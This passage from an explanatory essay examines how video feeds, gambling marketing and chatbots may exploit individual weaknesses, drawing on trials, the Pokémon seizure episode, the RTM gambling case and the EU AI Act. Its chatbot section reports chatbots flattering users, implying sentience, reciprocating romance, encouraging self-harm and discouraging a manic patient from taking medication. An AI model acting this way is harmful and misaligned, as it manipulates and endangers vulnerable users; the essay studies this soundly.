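Better videos and a stronger pull both raise the session from 11 videos to 21, but better videos double the benefit while a stronger pull halves it. A company that measures only viewing can't tell which of the two caused the increase. If it keeps whatever change produces the longest sessions, it will choose the last feed, which leaves people worse off than if they had never opened the app.

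In the model, this has a limit because the reflective side also decides whether to open the app. Someone who foresees the last outcome will stay away, so an app with too strong a pull loses users. This limit gives more protection to people who know their own weakness than to people who underestimate it.

Either kind of influence can raise p. Autoplay raises it for nearly everyone, while a personalised ranking could raise it for one viewer by finding the videos that this viewer can't stop watching. The Commission's proposal to drop viewing time as a signal fits the model, because a deliberate choice is more likely to come from the reflective side than a few more seconds of watching are. Explicit signals are not entirely safe either, since some chatbot users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had misled them.

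### Trials that change the feed or reduce its use

The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not by how much. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure this with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some of them to spend less time on social media and similar apps for three weeks. Use fell by 39% during the payments and stayed below its previous level in the weeks afterward. Others received a tool for setting their own daily limits and reduced their use by 16% without being paid to. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

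People who limit their own use show that they do not endorse all of it, and such evidence is rare in this field. But the estimate is an average and covers whole apps, so it does not separate the effects of endless scrolling and videos chosen for one person. The trial also did not examine how specialised each person's feed was.

In another trial, in late 2020, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a feed with the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, they report that these volunteers spent much less time on both platforms over three months, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

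Ranking therefore increases engagement, but a chronological feed ignores both what the user likes and what people in general like, the two parts of the factor model. Some of the drop in time spent may therefore reflect posts that are duller for everyone. A third feed, ranked only by average appeal across users, would separate the two effects. If people used it nearly as much as the personalised feed, most of the engagement gained by ranking would come from posts that appeal to people in general.

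### Whether feeds only follow existing interests

Another explanation for rabbit holes is people's existing interests. On this view, an unhappy teenager would look for sad videos anywhere, and the feed only makes them easier to find.

Some of the evidence supports this. The scripted accounts received betting videos because they had searched for and watched such videos. The boy in TikTok's control group searched mostly for sport and comedy but also for songs about loneliness and despair, and TikTok's reviewers thought these searches may have influenced his feed, according to Takvim's *TikTok’un gizli deneyi ortaya çıktı! 15 milyon kullanıcı etkilendi*, a Turkish newspaper report on the Bloomberg investigation.

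The strongest evidence comes from politics on YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then watched the videos the user had chosen next, while others followed only the recommendations. Those that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material on average, especially when the user had watched a lot of it. The users' own choices had done more than the recommendations to keep them watching partisan material.

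This may not apply to TikTok. YouTube users can choose from a page of videos, search or follow a link, while someone in the For You feed mostly chooses when to swipe. Political videos may also work differently from videos about sadness.

Even when a feed follows someone's existing interest, it can greatly increase how much they see about it. About 5,500 of the videos the boy saw in two weeks were about sadness or struggle, far more than he could have found by searching for songs. His existing interest explains the subject of these videos, but not why the feed showed him hundreds of them a day.

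It is harder to establish whether the videos then deepen the interest. Scripted accounts can't show this because their interests are fixed, and in donated histories researchers can't distinguish the effect from a change that would have happened anyway. The employee whose mood fell is a single case, and someone testing for negative content may expect to feel worse. The lasting effect in Allcott and colleagues' trial does show that using the apps builds a habit, because if people's wish to use them were fixed, use would have returned to its old level once the payments stopped, but this is not evidence about interest in particular subjects.

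### A weakness or a taste

These studies show that feeds find subjects people keep watching, but none shows a feed finding a weakness as distinct from a taste. The audits found that TikTok's feed specialised to the same degree in cooking, which is a taste for almost everyone, and betting, which is a weakness for some. The case that sad videos exploit a weakness rests on psychological research into repetition and low mood and on individual histories, rather than on measuring whether users would have preferred a different feed.

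The audits also could not have found a weakness peculiar to one person, because the auditors chose the topics in advance. They looked for sadness, dieting or gambling because they already knew that some people are vulnerable to these. They would have missed a feed that kept showing one man videos of house fires because he could not stop watching them.

Researchers could look for weaknesses directly by randomly assigning people either a feed ranked by averages or a personalised one, then asking them shortly after they watched a video whether they were glad to have seen it. If personalisation increased the number of videos that people finished and regretted, and those videos differed from person to person, the feed would be finding individual weaknesses. If regretted videos were much the same for everybody, or equally common in both feeds, the problem would lie in the shared features. Gambling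 companies already record how much each customer loses, which is a cruder measure of harm than regret.

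## Case reports: seizures, gambling and long chatbot conversations

Most evidence about serious harm to susceptible people comes from individual cases, because few experiments include enough people to catch a rare weakness and no ethics committee would let researchers provoke a psychotic episode to see who is susceptible. A well-documented case can establish what happened and in what order, but not what would have happened to the person otherwise, or how often the same thing happens, since uneventful cases go unreported.

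### The 1997 Pokémon broadcast

In December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which red and blue light alternated about 12 times a second. The sequence lasted six seconds according to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* and four according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*. Hundreds of viewers fell ill, most of them children. Of those who went to hospital with a seizure, 76% had never had one before.

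In people with photosensitive epilepsy, flashing lights or certain patterns can trigger seizures. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites a common estimate that one person in 4,000 has the condition. A larger group, between 0.3% and 8% of the population, shows an abnormal brain response to flashing light, but many of these people never have a seizure.

Nobody meant to hurt the viewers, so the broadcast was not an exploit in the strict sense. But a deliberate attacker could also reach a susceptible minority by broadcasting to everyone, without knowing who is susceptible. At a prevalence of one in 4,000, an audience of a million includes about 250 people with photosensitive epilepsy.

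Identifying the people who had seizures beforehand would have been much harder. Most had no earlier seizure in their medical records. Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, and up to twice as common in females as in males, but this narrows the search very little. Even if a teenage girl were ten times as likely as the average person to have photosensitive epilepsy, her chance would be only one in 400. Doctors diagnose photosensitivity by recording brain activity while they flash lights at the patient, so they find the weakness by exposing the person to a controlled version of the trigger.

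Researchers still disagree about how many viewers had seizures. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* states that 685 children did, while *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* refers more cautiously to "seizures and other symptoms". In a 2001 paper, Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew accepted that a small number of children had photosensitive seizures, but argued that these could not explain the symptoms reported by thousands of others. They attributed most of the outbreak to anxiety set off by dramatic news coverage. If they are right, the episode involved two weaknesses, because the flashing directly affected a small minority and the news then affected a much larger group who were not photosensitive.

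Britain and Japan developed broadcasting rules to prevent such seizures. In Britain, a television commercial had already triggered seizures in three viewers in 1993. The rules restrict flashes faster than three per second, flashing areas larger than a quarter of the screen, and some colour changes and moving patterns. The International Telecommunication Union later spread them worldwide. Fewer people in Japan had seizures attributed to television afterwards. The rules may have contributed, but parents and broadcasters had also become more careful.

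Limiting the area helps because a seizure starts only if the light stimulates enough of the visual cortex, and a larger image stimulates more of it. The review *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* includes a 1979 study in which television affected more photosensitive patients when they sat closer to the screen. Researchers could use what they learned from known patients to protect viewers who did not know they were photosensitive, because photosensitive people share much the same triggers. If each of them had reacted to a different image, regulators would have had no common trigger to restrict.

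### A gambling firm's records of one customer

A gambling firm can also use records of other customers to work out who will respond to an offer. In the English case *RTM v Bonne Terre*, a problem gambler whom the courts call RTM complained about the online betting company Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), including its marketing and use of his data from 2017 to early 2019. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that he alleged SBG sent him an average of two marketing emails a day.

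SBG held about 500 data points on each customer and updated them continuously, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, a news report on the first judgment. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* gives examples, such as the customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether SBG considered the customer "high value". SBG also used predictive models. One estimated which customers who bet before sports matches were likely to start betting during them, so that the marketing team could encourage those most likely to respond. Others predicted which bingo players would try side games, or identified unusually active customers to receive better offers.

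These models could rank people with a gambling addiction highly without identifying them as addicts, because a customer who cannot stop gambling probably responds to many offers and the models were trained to find responsive customers. SBG's witnesses accepted that some of the most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk of harm. The marketing team tracked how customers reacted to its campaigns, so the system used interaction data as well as data about other people.

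SBG's models identified RTM as a good prospect, but its separate system for stopping marketing to at-risk customers never rated his risk highly enough to do so. The judge found that a man of his modest means could not reach the system's financial triggers, even when he was spending all the money he could get. A fixed limit in pounds misses people whose losses are large only in relation to their income.

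The judge accepted that RTM had wanted the marketing at the time, and perhaps even craved it. After he recovered, he asked gambling firms for his data and was astonished to learn how SBG had used his behaviour to market to him. Few experiments on influence follow people long enough to record such a change of mind.

The case does not show how much the marketing cost RTM. He says it made him gamble and lose more, but the High Court decided to deal with liability first and remedies later. Compulsive gamblers would probably receive more offers even if the offers had no effect, because their gambling gives the firm more activity to respond to. To measure the average effect, SBG would have had to withhold offers from a random group of customers.

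### What the courts decided about RTM

European data protection law, which applied in Britain at the time, required SBG to obtain consent for its cookies and marketing emails. SBG also relied mainly on consent for its profiling. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". SBG's records indicated that RTM had ticked the relevant boxes, but in January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, and that even a well-designed consent process would fail for a few customers like him.

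The Court of Appeal allowed SBG's appeal on all five grounds in April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A court should consider what the customer did, what the firm told them and their general relationship, but not whether that particular customer was vulnerable. Otherwise, he reasoned, no firm could be sure it was complying with the law, because it might never learn that a customer was addicted or was being threatened by a third party.

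The appeal judges also rejected a middle position, supported by SBG and the Information Commissioner, that vulnerability would affect consent if the firm knew or should have known about it. Warby suggested that such knowledge might matter elsewhere in the law, for example in deciding whether a firm had used someone's data fairly. SBG had accepted that it could not rely on its own "legitimate interests" to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. The High Court had not found that SBG had such grounds.

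The Court of Appeal also corrected the factual account. The evidence did not show that SBG had used cookies for the marketing RTM complained about, because it had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. This makes the case more relevant to other firms, since any gambling company has to record its customers' bets and so has a detailed history of how they gamble without any outside surveillance.

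The court set aside the judgment against SBG and sent the case back to the High Court, which has not yet decided RTM's claims of unfair processing. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court gave RTM permission in September 2026 to bring part of a further appeal.

### What the chat logs record

A chatbot receives far more personal information than a betting site, because users describe their beliefs and feelings in their own words. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined 19 people's chatbot logs, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The users, or in some cases their relatives, reported psychological harm, and all the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a small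 number were extremely long.

A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, such as by praising the user or giving the user's ideas grand significance. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express such interest itself within the next three messages.

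After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages may encourage people to continue, or may be more common in conversations with people who were already absorbed.

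These logs show chatbots responding to individual users over long periods, but they are weaker evidence that the chatbots found weaknesses peculiar to those users. The same themes recurred, with nine of the 19 logs involving a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussing whether AI is sentient. A chatbot that agrees with everyone will endorse one user's theory of physics and another's belief in a spiritual mission, using the same tactic on personal content that each user supplies.

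Users sometimes adapted the chatbot themselves. One asked it for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it, in effect searching for inputs that made the chatbot behave as they wished. A company looking only at the final conversation might conclude that its chatbot had learned how to keep this person engaged, when the person had shaped its behavior through their prompts.

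Drift is also hard to notice in any single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who move towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A safety test that uses one message at a time could therefore miss the drift.

*DelusionEval* (2026) gets around this by reusing real conversations. It has current chatbots continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users and compares their replies with the original model's. Current chatbots still showed behaviour associated with delusional spirals. Researchers can copy and reset the chatbot's side of a conversation this way, but they cannot see how the person would have responded to a different reply. They could also measure how much a chatbot adapts by giving it the same final message with the full history, a shortened history and no history.

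The researchers also had no comparison group, so they could not tell from the 19 logs whether harmful conversations differ from ordinary ones. Chatbots may flatter people just as often when nothing goes wrong. But safeguards did fail in some serious conversations. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

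### How many users are affected

Companies can search all their conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, a group that partly overlaps with the other two. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was roughly 560,000 people.

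These figures count signs of illness, whatever their cause. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so some ChatGPT users would show signs of psychosis even if the chatbot had no effect on them. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false alarms, which can greatly inflate the count when a condition is rare. Suppose only 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis and the system found them all. If it also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, the total would come to 0.07%, and most of the flags would be false alarms.

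Clinical records give a rough idea of how often doctors see a possible link between chatbots and illness, but not of how common such cases are among users. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large collection of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. Doctors may not ask about chatbots, so the notes may miss some patients. Doctors may also mention a chatbot because the patient talked about it constantly, even if it did not cause the illness.

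### Whether the illness came first

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. A complaint gives only one side's account, and even a complete chat log may not show whether the chatbot caused an illness, worsened it or merely recorded it.

The order of events sometimes suggests that illness came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot cannot have caused the original delusion, although it could have made treatment harder.

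In another case, the heavy use came first. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she went to hospital. The chatbot had told her, among other things, that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived with a low-grade fever and fluctuating confusion, and doctors investigated possible physical causes. The order of events alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused her condition.

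*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who developed mania after taking several drugs at a recreational event. He then talked at length with ChatGPT, which affirmed his belief in a spiritual awakening, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

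Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode. The chatbot is more directly linked to the man's refusal of medicine, because he cited its advice when he refused. He might still have refused without that advice, since people with mania often do not believe they are ill. He improved after the hospital restricted his use of chatbots, but he had also stopped taking drugs, slept more and received treatment.

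Psychosis linked to chatbot use may require both an existing vulnerability and the chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that the vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's tendency to agree and to make things up. Similarly, neither photosensitive epilepsy nor flashing light causes a seizure alone. On this account, a person's existing vulnerability does not rule out the chatbot as a cause, and it helps explain why the same flattery harms one user but not most others.

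A company could estimate how much chatbots contribute to psychiatric illness by introducing a safer model to randomly chosen users first and comparing how often each group later needed psychiatric care. TikTok created a similar comparison when it decided to withhold a safeguard from some users, but a company that planned one could tell participants and stop early if harm appeared. The results would show whether a safer model prevents illness or whether just as many people become ill without the chatbot being involved.

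### What the EU's AI Act covers

Two prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, cover exploits of this kind. The first bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires actual or likely significant harm, but applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique.

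The second ban covers a purely personal weakness only if it results from one of the listed circumstances. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices define vulnerability broadly, including cognitive and emotional susceptibility, but do not extend the Act's list of causes. Loneliness, for example, does not qualify as a social situation because anyone can experience it.

The boundary is less clear for the people in these cases. The Act counts long-term mental impairments as disabilities, so a lasting psychotic illness could qualify and a severe gambling disorder arguably could. A brief episode after drug use probably would not. The second ban would not protect someone who simply cannot stop watching videos of house fires, however well a system had learned to exploit this.

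That person could still rely on the first ban. In its guidelines, the Commission gives personalised messages that exploit individual vulnerabilities as an example of manipulation. It also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, as the chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings did. But a regulator would have to show that the system used such a technique, which could be difficult if the system had only selected ordinary videos for a feed.

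The requirement of significant harm is also harder to meet for a weakness that only one person has. A regulator can't use other people's cases to show that harm was reasonably likely, as it could for a common weakness, so the main evidence may be the harm that this person has already suffered.
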